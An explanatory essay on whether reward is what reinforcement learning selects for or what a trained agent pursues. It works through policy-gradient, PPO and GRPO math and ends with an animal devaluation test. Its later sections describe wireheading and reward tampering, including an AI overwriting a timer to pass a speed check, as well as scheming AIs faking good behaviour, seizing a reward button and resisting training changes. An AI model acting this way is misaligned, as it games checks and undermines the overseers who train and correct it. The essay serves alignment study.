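# Two meanings of "optimization target": reward as what training selects for and reward as what an agent pursues

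## The claim that reward is not the optimization target, and the words needed to read it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error, and a number called the reward records how well each attempt went. Researchers have used it to train Go-playing programs, robots that handle objects and, more recently, language models. Training can optimize reward even if the trained agent does not. Optimizing reward in training means adjusting the agent until it scores well, which doesn't settle what the trained agent aims at, if it aims at anything.

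On 25 July 2022 Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems aim at what people intend), published *Reward is not the optimization target* on the discussion forum LessWrong. People have argued about the essay ever since, and a fair part of the argument is about whether the title denies that training selects for reward or that an agent pursues it. Explaining why requires about a dozen terms.

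### Basic terms

Suppose engineers want a robot that puts trash in a bin. The robot has a camera, an arm, and a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a probability for each possible next movement. That network is the policy, the mapping from situations to actions. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The agent is the thing that acts, here the robot with its network, and the environment is whatever it acts on.

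The engineers then write a reward function, a rule that sets the reward to 1 when a piece of trash lands in the bin and 0 at every other moment. The reward signal is the number that the learning process actually receives. Usually the two agree, and "reward" can refer to both. But suppose that a person watches the robot and delivers each 1 by pressing a button, an arrangement Turner uses as an example. Then anyone who presses the button, including the robot, produces the signal, whether or not trash has landed in the bin.

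One attempt at the task, say two minutes in a messy room, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so a robot that bins three pieces of trash earns a return of 3. Many methods also discount, which means that they shrink a reward according to how late it comes. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

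and with $\gamma = 0.9$ a piece of trash that lands in the bin at $t = 10$ counts for about 0.35 instead of 1. Both the room and the policy involve chance, so what matters for training is the expected return, the average over all the ways an episode could go.

During training, the robot runs through many episodes, and after each batch a learning algorithm changes the parameters so that movements that led to high return become more probable. Run time is any moment when the network turns an image into a movement. After training, the engineers freeze the parameters and put the robot in somebody's kitchen, where it keeps binning trash although nobody presses a button any more. Even during training, as Vladimir Mikulik (2019) points out in *Utility ≠ Reward*, the policy normally chooses each action without using the reward signal, which serves only to improve the policy afterwards. What training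 has put into the network by then is a separate and harder question.

Textbooks often blur this distinction. In *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, the opening chapter of a beginners' course, OpenAI first says that the agent's goal is to maximize its cumulative reward. It later says that the goal of reinforcement learning is to select a policy that maximizes expected return, which places the goal in the procedure that picks the robot's parameters rather than in the robot. OpenAI also notes that people often swap the words "policy" and "agent", as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward." The choice of subject matters very little for building a working trash robot, but it matters more for predicting what a much smarter robot would do once it had worked out what the button does.

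In reinforcement learning, a "model" can mean a model of the environment, which is a function that predicts the state and reward that will follow an action. OpenAI's *Part 2: Kinds of RL Algorithms* (2018) sorts methods by whether they use one. Model-based methods use the model to look ahead and compare the likely results of several choices before the agent decides. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, is a well-known example. The trash robot's training is model-free, meaning it uses no such model, and so is PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm. PPO and the simpler REINFORCE are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly to make actions followed by high return more probable.

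"Model-free" describes the algorithm that the engineers wrote. A large enough network might still learn to do some planning of its own during model-free training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the other pair of terms to describe such cases, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The base objective is the criterion the training process uses to select among possible systems; in reinforcement learning it is generally the expected return. The mesa-objective is the criterion a trained system uses to select among its own possible outputs, if it runs such a search at all. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) Many systems have no mesa-objective. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which does no searching itself, although a designer searched through possible shapes for one that keeps water in.

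### What Turner claims

Near the top of the essay, Turner quotes a standard textbook's statement that reinforcement learning means learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". He thinks many people, including the textbook's authors, wrongly conclude from such sentences that very capable trained policies will seek reward. He adds that he drew the same conclusion himself, even with a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning. He calls the kind of agent they expect a "reward optimizer", which is roughly an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward over doing the task when it cannot do both. He makes two numbered claims against this expectation.

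1. Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily".
2. Reward is not a kind of utility function.

Two adverbs qualify the first claim. To value something "intrinsically" is to value it for its own sake, so a robot that pressed the button only because this got more trash into bins would not count. "Primarily" leaves room for weaker motives, and Turner expects generally intelligent agents to have some secondary values around reward, much as some people care about pleasure without making it their main goal. The claim is also a forecast. Turner writes "will not" in the numbered sentence but "probably won't" in the heading of the discussion that follows, and grants near the end of the essay that reward can be an agent's optimization target.

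The second claim is about what sort of thing reward is. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good that outcome is. Turner thinks most practitioners read reward this way, so that the 1 for a binned piece of trash measures how good it is to have the trash put away. He instead describes the 1 by its effect on training. The learning algorithm uses it to change the network, which ends up with better routines for recognizing trash, seeking it out and dropping it in the right place. He would even replace the word "reward", which suggests pleasure, with "cognition-updater". His description already fits reward shaping, in which engineers give extra reward for intermediate steps. A trash robot might get 0.1 for closing its gripper on a can. Engineers choose that number because it helps the robot learn, not because they think a gripped can is worth a tenth of a binned one.

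An experimenter could in principle refute the first claim by training a robot that reliably goes for the button, and Turner concedes that whether this claim holds might depend on the choice of algorithm. He thinks the second claim holds for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates to the network. Someone could therefore fully accept the second claim and still expect those updates to eventually produce an agent that cares about little except reward.

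In a December 2025 follow-up, Turner said he should have listed a third claim that he had been making throughout: reward is not the optimization target *by definition*. Turner recalls that in 2022 prominent writers were predicting disaster from reinforcement learning as if the term itself implied reward-seeking. The third claim is the most modest of the three, since it requires only that anyone who predicts a reward-seeking agent give a reason beyond the definition of reinforcement learning. Turner notes that it would remain true even if training one day produced such an agent.

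### Changes to the text

Turner has edited the essay since he published it, and two of his changes bear on how much he is claiming.

In the first version, Turner described reward in policy-gradient methods as reinforcing the computations that preceded it. On that account, when the robot bins a can and receives a reward of 1, the reward strengthens whatever computations the network performed just beforehand. In a note dated 15 November 2022, Turner withdrew this as "not true in general". The revised text describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. An update may do this by strengthening a computation that the network already performs or by building a new one. But near the end Turner still writes that what reward does is "reinforce computations which lead to it", and his explanation of why the robot would leave the button alone still relies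 on which thoughts past reward has reinforced. How much the correction weakens that explanation depends on the mathematics of the update.

In the second change, on 18 September 2023, Turner added a line near the top that limits the post to "the model-free policy gradient setting", with PPO and REINFORCE as examples. Below it, he left the original sentences saying that he began with model-free approaches, had since considered a few model-based ones, and thought that the key lessons applied to the general case. From the start he had allowed one exception, AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward, which he set aside as irrelevant in practice. The essay now contains both a broad claim and a narrow one, and people who quote it do not always make clear which they mean.

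In the 2025 follow-up, Turner kept the claims but dropped one of his arguments for the first claim. He had argued that reward-seeking could become an agent's main motive only if it took hold early in training, when the agent knows nothing about reward. He now accepts that language models are different, because they have already learned the concept of reward from their training text by the time reinforcement learning begins.

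### Two readings of "optimization target"

"Optimization target" in the title can mean two things. It can be the quantity that training uses to decide how to change the parameters (the selection reading), or what the trained system aims at when it chooses (the goal reading).

Hubinger and colleagues drew this distinction before Turner, who does not claim to have discovered it. They separated a system's "purpose", what it is optimized to do, from its "goal", what it optimizes for. Mikulik, one of those colleagues, described the same contrast as "optimised" versus "optimising" and gave the example of an agent trained on mazes where the exit door always happens to be red. The agent gets its reward for reaching the exit. The experimenters then freeze its policy and move it to new mazes, where the exits are blue and there are red objects elsewhere. The agent may find the exits as well as before,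 it may twitch or walk into walls, or it may competently head for the red objects. On the selection reading, the target is the same in all three cases because the training was the same. On the goal reading, the agent that finds exits and the agent that finds red objects have different targets, and the agent that walks into walls may not have one. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) draws a similar line between a "success metric", which for a reinforcement-learning agent is the output of the reward function, and the "target states" that its learned policy leads it to pursue.

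In a footnote, Turner credits *Utility ≠ Reward* with the observation that an agent optimized by reward need not be optimizing for that reward, and says he means to go further. He doubts that trained agents will strongly optimize any reward signal, and he denies that reward encodes a goal.

Turner's first claim denies the goal reading, since his own gloss refers to "the trained agent's optimization target". The third claim is that the goal reading does not follow from the selection reading by definition. The second claim is harder to classify because the forum version concludes that reward is "not an optimization target at all", which, read literally, also rules out the selection reading. Yet later in the same essay, Turner imagines someone asking whether training implicitly selects for agents with high cumulative reward. He answers "Yeah", then argues that much less follows from this than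 people suppose. When he restated the second claim in 2025, he concluded instead that reward "does not automatically describe the values of the trained AI", which is compatible with saying that training optimizes reward.

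## How reward selects a policy's parameters

Writing out the policy-gradient update takes only a few lines of algebra and shows whether the training optimizes reward. In 2023, Turner limited his essay to policy-gradient methods.

### One update

REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, repeats four steps. The policy acts for one episode. The learning algorithm adds up the rewards to get the return. For each action taken, it computes which direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable in that situation. Then it multiplies that direction by the return and moves the parameters a short distance along the result. A positive return makes the actions more probable, a negative one less probable, and a return of zero changes nothing.

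To see why this raises reward, write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, $s_t$ for the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action taken there, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the policy gave to that action. A trajectory $\tau$ is the whole sequence of situations and actions in an episode, $p_\theta(\tau)$ is its probability under the policy, and $R(\tau)$ is its return. The objective $J$ is the expected return:

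$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ lists how fast $J$ changes as each parameter changes, so it points in the direction in which $J$ rises most steeply. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives it as follows. The return of a given trajectory does not depend on $\theta$. Changing the parameters only changes how probable each trajectory is, and therefore

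$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau).$$

Nobody can sum over every possible trajectory, but the identity $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$ turns the sum into an average, which a computer can estimate by running episodes. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for what happened next. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain $\theta$. What remains is

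$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over trajectories that the policy produces. REINFORCE runs an episode, computes the quantity in the brackets, multiplies it by a step size $\alpha$ and adds the result to $\theta$.

A small enough step along the true gradient changes $J$ by about $\alpha \lVert \nabla_\theta J \rVert^2$, which is never negative. An estimate from one episode is noisy and can point in a direction that lowers $J$, but the estimates average out to the true gradient. REINFORCE therefore climbs $J$, and the selection reading is true of it. The climb is only local, so training can settle on a decent policy and never find a very different one that would earn more.

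Reward enters the final formula once, as a number that multiplies a direction of change in the parameters. The update doesn't require the rule that produced the number, so a person can train a robot by pressing a button to give reward. For the same reason, training adjusts the parameters to increase the expected reward signal, even when some of the rewards came from pressing the button by accident.

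The update also assigns credit imprecisely. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as raising the probability of "actions correlated with high return". If the robot spins around once and then bins a can, the update makes both the spin and the grab more probable. One standard refinement counts only the rewards that came after an action, since an action cannot affect earlier ones, but the spin came before the reward, so it still gets credit. Separating the spin's effect from the grab's takes many more episodes.

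### A policy with one parameter

Suppose a policy chooses between two levers, or arms. It has one parameter $\theta$ and picks the left arm with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $\theta$ increases and equals 0.5 at $\theta = 0$. The left arm gives a reward of 1 and the right arm gives 0, so the expected return $J$ is $\sigma(\theta)$.

Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a step size of 1. The policy picks left and receives a return of 1. The gradient of $\log \sigma(\theta)$ is $1 - \sigma(\theta)$, which is 0.5 here, so the update moves $\theta$ from 0 to 0.5. The probability of picking left rises from 0.50 to about 0.62. If the policy had picked right, the return would have been 0 and $\theta$ would not have changed. The average change over the two cases is 0.25, which equals the slope of $J$ at $\theta = 0$.

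If the experimenters freeze $\theta$ at 0.5 and move the payoff to the right arm, the policy still picks left 62 percent of the time, and its expected return falls from 0.62 to 0.38. The policy chooses an arm by computing $\sigma(0.5)$ and drawing a random number, and neither step uses reward. If the experimenters switch learning back on, the learning algorithm lowers $\theta$ to about −0.12 after the first rewarded pull of the right arm, which reduces the probability of left to 0.47.

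A policy this small can't represent a goal. The example therefore shows that selection by reward doesn't require a network to pursue reward, but not that large networks never do. A network with memory that could observe its own payouts, and was trained on arms that changed places mid-episode, might well learn to pursue those payouts.

### Baselines, clipping and critics

Practical methods extend REINFORCE, mostly to reduce noise. The simplest extension subtracts a number, called a baseline, from the return before the multiplication. With a baseline of 0.5, picking left in the example gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, which moves $\theta$ up by 0.25. Picking right gives $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, which makes right less probable and so also moves $\theta$ up by 0.25. The average step is the same as before, but now every pull produces it. Any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average step unchanged,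 because the action probabilities always sum to 1 and the baseline's effects therefore cancel out on average.

With a baseline, a reward's effect depends on its size relative to the baseline. A reward of 1 makes an action less probable if the baseline is 2. This is only weak support for Turner's second claim, that reward is not a kind of utility function, because adding a constant to the utility of every outcome also leaves their ranking unchanged.

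PPO adds a limit on how far one batch of experience can push the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several gradient steps on the same batch, which saves data but can wreck the policy. Their objective for each action is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big).$$

$A$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action did than expected, and $\rho$ is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the policy collected the batch. The clip function keeps $\rho$ within $\varepsilon$ of 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a starting probability of 0.5, a rewarded left pull has no further effect once the probability of left passes 0.6. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of −0.39 without the clip and 0.82 with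 it at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

PPO performs gradient ascent on a surrogate for $J$. The surrogate has the same slope as the unclipped objective at the start of each batch and flattens as the policy moves away from its starting point. Reward still determines which way the parameters move, so the selection reading also holds for PPO, though a little more loosely.

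PPO also usually replaces the fixed baseline with a learned one. A value function, or critic, predicts the return that will follow from a given situation, and training adjusts it to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the actual returns. The critic is therefore the component trained to predict reward. The policy, called the actor here, is a separate function. In the pseudocode that *Reinforcement Learning* gives for a basic actor-critic method, the actor alone supplies the action at each step, and the critic appears only in the lines that compute the updates. If the engineers deleted the critic after training, the robot would behave exactly as before. This is true of actor-critic methods of this kind, but in Q-learning, another family of methods, the agent derives its actions from the value estimates themselves.

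However, engineers commonly build the actor and the critic as one network with two outputs. Errors in predicting reward then change layers that the actor also uses, and those layers may come to carry information about expected return. The actor could use that information to pursue return, though it need not, and a wholly separate actor might lack it. It is unclear how often this matters. Schulman and colleagues kept the two networks separate in their robotics comparison, and Murphy cites an argument that separate networks can work better because the actor and critic need different features.

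### How reward enters the training of language models

Language models are trained with the same mathematics. According to *VICT* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, most methods that scale to large models use policy-gradient objectives. The situation is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. It may come from a reward model (a second network trained on human preferences between answers) or from a program that checks the answer.

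DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such run in detail. To train a model called R1-Zero, the company sampled 16 answers to each question. A program gave each answer a reward for being correct and another for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. The advantage of answer $i$ was

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Leave the formatting reward aside and suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean, and the question gives the policy no push in any direction. Over the run, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

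This method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no critic and instead takes its baseline from the other answers to the same question. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that methods for training reasoning models have converged on this design, so in many current systems no component learns to predict reward during reinforcement learning. Without a critic, GRPO assigns credit less precisely. It typically gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a mistaken step becomes more probable if the answer ends up correct.

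In another experiment, *Unlocking the Critic* trained a model on mathematics with ordinary PPO, froze the critic, and then used the critic's calibrated predictions as the only reward for further training. The predictions were biased by the length of the answer, and the policy could exploit that bias until the score was reduced to two values. Although the reward now came from a predictor of reward, it still acted on the policy only through the updates.

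These runs don't always optimize reward alone. DeepSeek-AI added a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, though Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many reasoning runs now omit it. DeepSeek-AI also declined to use reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen policies learn to score well on such models without improving. That decision concerns reward as what training selects for, and it makes sense whatever the policy pursues, because training selects for whatever signal the engineers supply.

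The policy never receives its rewards as text. R1-Zero's prompt template contains instructions to write a reasoning process and then an answer, each inside its own tags. It does not mention reward. The program computes rewards after the model finishes writing, and they affect later answers only by changing the parameters.

### What return cannot distinguish

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* uses the selection reading to argue against the goal reading. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal state, and the goal is the only red object around. The paper argues that selecting for reward then also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. An agent that seeks red, one that tries to finish the task and one that seeks reward could all take the same actions in training. They would then produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities and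 have the same $J$, so selection by return could not favor one over another.

The two-armed example can be extended to show that policies with the same expected return in training can behave differently elsewhere. The policy now has two parameters, $a$ for a preference for the left arm and $b$ for a preference for red. It picks left with probability $\sigma(a+b)$ when the left arm is red and $\sigma(a-b)$ when the right arm is red. In training, the left arm is always red and always gives a reward. Policies with $(a, b)$ equal to $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ all pick left 73 percent of the time, so they earn the same expected return. If the right arm is red instead, they pick left 73, 27 and 50 percent of the time, respectively.

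Something other than return must determine which of these policies training produces, possibly the starting values of $a$ and $b$. Every update in this example changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant, and a policy that starts out preferring red to left keeps preferring it by the same margin.

Architecture also affects what the policy learns. Suppose the network registers colour three times as strongly as position, so that the probability of left in training is $\sigma(a+3b)$. One rewarded pull then moves $a$ from 0 to 0.5 and $b$ from 0 to 1.5. With the right arm painted red, this policy picks left only 2 percent of the time. It has learned to follow the colour, although position predicted the reward just as well.

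Selection also depends on which episodes occur. If the experimenters paint the right arm red in half the episodes while the left arm still gives the reward, rewarded pulls increase $b$ in one half and decrease it in the other, but increase $a$ in both. This breaks the tie, and policies that go left now earn higher return. In a larger environment, the agent's own exploration helps determine whether episodes that separate the policies occur. A trash robot that never presses the reward button gives the learning algorithm no data about how much reward pressing it would bring.

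Turner concludes that selection gives reward-seekers no advantage over agents that just pick up a lot of trash. He also cites evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Agents that behave alike throughout training do earn the same return, but the updates can still favour one kind over the other. In the example with strong colour, two equally good predictors of reward gained influence at very different rates. A network's design or pretraining could likewise make reward-seeking easier to learn. Turner allows for this in a footnote, saying that updates probably build most easily on concepts a network already has.

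The same two parameters show why Turner had to withdraw his original description, in which reward strengthens the computations that came before it. If the policy starts at $a=2$ and $b=-2$, it favours the left arm and is biased against red. A left pull that earns a reward of 1 then moves $a$ to 2.5 and $b$ to −1.5. Both biases influenced the choice just before the reward, but the update strengthened the one towards the left arm and weakened the one against red. Had $b$ started at zero, with $a$ still at 2, it would have risen to about 0.12, giving colour an influence it did not have before.

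This weakens Turner's explanation that the robot would leave the button alone because past reward had never reinforced thoughts about reward. On the corrected account, such a thought can be reinforced even if it never drove an earlier action. If the network merely represents "this will be rewarded" while the robot bins a can, an update can make that signal start to influence the robot's actions. Turner's explanation still works for a robot that has no internal signal for reward, but it is less convincing for a language model that already has the concept before reinforcement learning begins.

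## What it would mean for an agent to pursue reward

On the goal reading, the optimization target is whatever the trained system aims at when it chooses. But "this robot pursues reward" can still mean several things. It could describe how the robot's network works, or only what the robot would choose. "Reward" could refer to the program classifying a can as in the bin, or to a number in a computer's memory. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the robot and still disagree about whether it pursues reward.

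### Goals inside the system and goals in its choices

A represented goal is one that a system encodes internally and uses to compare its options. If reward were a represented goal for the trash robot, its network would encode how much reward each option would bring, and the robot would tend to choose the option with the highest encoded reward. A dispositional account defines the robot's goal only by what it would choose, regardless of what its network encodes.

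Turner defines a reward optimizer by its dispositions. The agent must get a lot of reward and reliably prefer reward to the finished task when it cannot have both. He adds in *Reward is not the optimization target* that such an agent need not explicitly represent reward or search for it.

Under this definition, Turner's first claim is stronger than the claim that trained networks don't represent reward as a goal. Suppose the robot bumps into the reward button by accident early in training. The update makes pressing more likely, and after enough accidents the robot heads for the button whenever it sees it and ignores the trash. A reflex such as "if the button is in view, press it" would produce this behaviour even if nothing in the network represented reward. If the reflex is reliable enough, the robot is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition.

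Turner considers nearly the same case, in which an AI "bops" the button while exploring. He says engineers should keep the button away from the AI until it can model the effects of pressing it. He needs this extra advice because his main argument, that past reward never reinforced thoughts about reward, does not rule out an AI that presses the button by reflex.

A system can also represent reward as its goal and still fail to meet the definition. For example, a robot might rank its options by expected reward but have only ever received reward for binning trash, and not know what the button does. If it has to choose between pressing the button and binning a can that will earn nothing, it bins the can because it wrongly expects a reward for doing so.

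The two accounts agree more often as situations become more varied. A reflex for pressing one red button fails when the engineers replace the button with a switch on another wall. If an agent keeps finding its way to reward by routes it never used in training, something inside it probably tracks reward. In his 2025 follow-up, Turner predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. Under his demanding standard for proving him wrong, a system must choose reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time across diverse tasks, and it must try to influence the reward signal itself. This standard is dispositional, but in the same post he describes what he had argued against as a system that tries to optimize reward for its own sake, for example by searching at run time for the input its reward model scores highest. That description is much closer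 to a represented goal, so anyone testing the claim has to decide which version to test.

### From the task to the parameter update

Suppose the engineers replace the person at the button with a camera above the bin. The robot drops in a can, and the camera sends a picture to a program, the reward function, which outputs 1. The computer stores that number in memory, and the learning algorithm reads it and updates the parameters. In ordinary training these events happen together, so agents that pursue different events in the sequence can behave identically. Their behavior can differ when they have a chance to cause a later event without the earlier ones.

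Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in a reply to Turner's follow-up that people draw this causal chain and ask where on it an agent intervenes, or where its planning aims. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* gives separate names to interventions at different points. For the trash robot, the possibilities look like this:

- An agent that aims at trash being in the bin keeps binning it when somebody unplugs the camera.
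- An agent that aims at the evidence holds a photograph of a falling can in front of the camera. The post calls this input tampering.
- An agent that aims at the program's output might use the photograph too, but it could also rewrite the program to return 1 whatever the camera shows.
- An agent that aims at the stored number can bypass the program and write to memory directly. The post reserves the word "wireheading" for this and compares it to taking drugs that act on the brain's dopamine system.
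- An agent that aims at the parameter update wants training to reinforce what it has just done.

Aiming at the update would be a strange goal, and Turner asks why an AI would want to reinforce itself "into a certain corner of its policy space". It also differs from aiming at a high reward number. Under GRPO, the method that trained R1-Zero, equal rewards for a whole group of answers reinforce none of them. An agent that wanted high numbers could therefore write the top score into memory for every answer, but an agent that wanted reinforcement would have to leave some scores low.

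Specification gaming, or scoring well by an unintended solution, happens near the start of the chain. For example, the robot might tip out the bin and put the same cans back in. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* describes this as caring about the real world in the wrong way, and the kinds of tampering as not caring about it. Byrnes takes Turner's point to be roughly that the incidents people call "reward hacking" always fall in the early half of the chain, although people discuss them as if the agent had aimed at the signal at the end.

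It is sometimes hard to tell whether an agent is pursuing reward. Another reader described an AI that was supposed to make a function run quickly but instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Byrnes counts the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, but accepts that there are probably edge cases. Joe Carlsmith has the same difficulty in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour in training. He starts the "reward process" roughly where somebody or something begins to observe and evaluate the agent's behaviour. The "specified goal" comes before that point, and is what the process rewards as long as nobody tampers with it. Under this distinction, a robot whose goal is for trash to be in the bin is not pursuing reward. But Carlsmith doubts that anyone could identify a single privileged specified goal, because the answer depends on where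 the reward process begins.

Carlsmith also points out that an agent could care about the reward process in different ways. A model trained in 2023 might want to behave in ways that the 2023 process would score highly, and keep wanting this after a new process replaces it in 2024. It would have little reason to interfere with the new process. Another model might want a high score from whatever process is in use, which gives it a reason to predict changes and perhaps to influence them. Carlsmith thinks the second kind is more likely, because continued training would penalize a model that followed the old process wherever the two processes score behavior differently.

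If engineers use only some episodes for training, one agent might try to get its episodes selected, while another behaves in ways that would score well if those episodes were selected. An agent might also want reward only within the current episode, or over all time. A robot that cares only about reward in the current two minutes has no reason to spend them securing the button for next week.

These differences matter a great deal once the robot is in a kitchen where no program is scoring it. If it aims to raise a number in memory, it no longer has a number to raise, but if it aims at whatever the old program would have scored highly, it can still pursue that aim and may behave exactly like a robot that wants the trash binned. Carlsmith calls the whole subject "extremely messy" and asks for experiments to replace this sort of speculation.

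The agent also cannot tell from the rewards it receives whether its goal is the reward itself or the state of the world that people are rewarding. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyses an idealized agent that has to infer its goal from its observations. If people send it a large reward because they like the state of the world, it may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute that. This result applies to an agent that forms hypotheses about its goal, which a policy trained by REINFORCE need not do.

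### Reward as an end and as a means

An agent pursues reward terminally if it wants reward for its own sake, and instrumentally if it wants reward as a means to something else. To illustrate the instrumental case, Carlsmith imagines an employee whose brain is hooked up to a machine that keeps adjusting it to improve his widget engineering. The employee wants to compose music and hopes to be free of the machine one day with that desire intact. He might therefore engineer widgets as well as he can, so that the machine doesn't change him. An AI could likewise seek reward to keep training from changing some unrelated goal.

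An agent can also do a task as a means to reward. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes describes an AI that wants people to press its reward button much as an addict wants a drug. People could tell it that they will press the button if it writes a working app or improves a solar cell, and it would try very hard. Byrnes thinks this is a terrible plan, because the AI would also want to seize the button and get rid of anyone who might switch it off. Until it had the chance to do that, its hard work would be no evidence that it cared about the task.

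Turner's first claim, that agents will not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily", depends on the distinction. In the comments on Turner's essay, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to Turner's denial that reward "magically" spawns thoughts about reward and reinforces them. Ngo argued that sufficiently intelligent policies will have the concept of reward anyway, because they will understand machine learning and their own situation. Turner agreed, and explained that he was denying that the thoughts would both appear and be reinforced by training. He wondered whether he should have added "into terminal values", and he changed "magically" to "automatically".

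Ngo replied that Turner would then need to explain how terminal values differ from instrumental ones, a distinction Ngo found fuzzy even in humans. He argued that if reward is likely to become a strong instrumental value, that is some reason to think it could also become a terminal one, unless very different processes produce the two.

The policy-gradient update gives Ngo some support, because its formula doesn't distinguish wanting reward for itself from wanting it as protection. But the distinction still matters, because if two agents with these motives learn that nobody will ever update them again, only the one that wanted protection loses its reason to seek reward.

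### The pizza choice

Turner's definition also serves as a test. His example is a choice between receiving reward without eating a pizza and eating the pizza without receiving reward. The robot could choose between having the reward button pressed without binning a can and binning a can with the button disconnected. It has to know what each option involves, because otherwise it may choose the can expecting the usual reward.

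An agent that reliably picks the button press meets the definition, but it might want reward as a means to something else, like the employee with the machine. If the offer includes control of the button, the agent might also have a different motive. Turner cites Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the button to prevent updates it would not endorse, which Pope classes as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. An experimenter could reduce this problem by offering a single press without control of the button.

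The choice as Turner describes it also doesn't show which part of the chain the agent cares about. A more informative version would offer the agent several options, each breaking the chain at a different point:

| Option | What the agent gets | What it does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Bin a can with the camera covered | The finished task | Evidence, output, number, update |
| Show the camera a photograph while the program is off | The evidence | Task, output, number, update |
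| Make the program output 1 while the memory is disconnected | The output | Task, evidence, number, update |
| Write 1 into memory while learning is off | The stored number | Task, evidence, output, update |

An agent might reliably write a reward value to memory even though no training update would follow. If it understood its options and had no further use for the number, it would be hard to describe the agent as wanting anything else.

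A single choice is also weak evidence of an agent's main motive. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself if they could have only one. But he thinks people are usually only weakly motivated by pleasure, and he doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal. Someone who would give up a pizza for the pleasure of eating it might refuse to give up a friend for the pleasure of friendship. To support the claim that an agent "primarily" pursues reward, an experimenter would need to observe many choices with different things at stake.

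An agent with something to hide could also choose strategically. Carlsmith mentions "honest tests", in which people offer an AI something such as computing resources to use as it likes, and notes that a scheming AI might have to reason about whether to reveal its goals. An apparent preference for finishing the task is therefore weaker evidence when the agent suspects somebody is watching.

### The devaluation test

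To find out what an action is for, psychologists who study animals can train an animal to perform an action that produces some outcome, make that outcome less valuable to the animal, and see whether its behaviour changes before any retraining.

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever that gave them one flavour of Ensure, a nutritional drink. Before one test, each mouse had a 45-minute feeding period in which it could drink that flavour. Before another, it got a different flavour instead. The researchers then counted how often the mice pressed the lever when it no longer gave any drink. Mice with limited training pressed significantly less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after the other one. A mouse pressing out of habit would have carried on, so these mice had apparently been pressing to get that drink.

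The test has to be unrewarded. If the lever still delivered the drink, a mouse could try it, find the drink unappealing and learn to press less, which would show only that it can learn. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, a study of rats that worked for grain and sucrose pellets, likewise explains that without rewards, the rats have to rely on what they already represent about their actions and the outcomes. Afterwards, the researchers let the rats eat both foods freely to check that the devaluation had worked.

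Engineers can run the equivalent of an unrewarded test on an AI system by freezing its parameters. The test makes sense only for an agent that can take in new information at run time. The one-parameter policy from the two-armed example fails automatically, because it has no input through which it could learn that anything has changed. Suppose engineers freeze the parameters of a more capable trash robot, which then learns from a message that cans no longer earn reward and bottles do. The engineers then watch what it collects.

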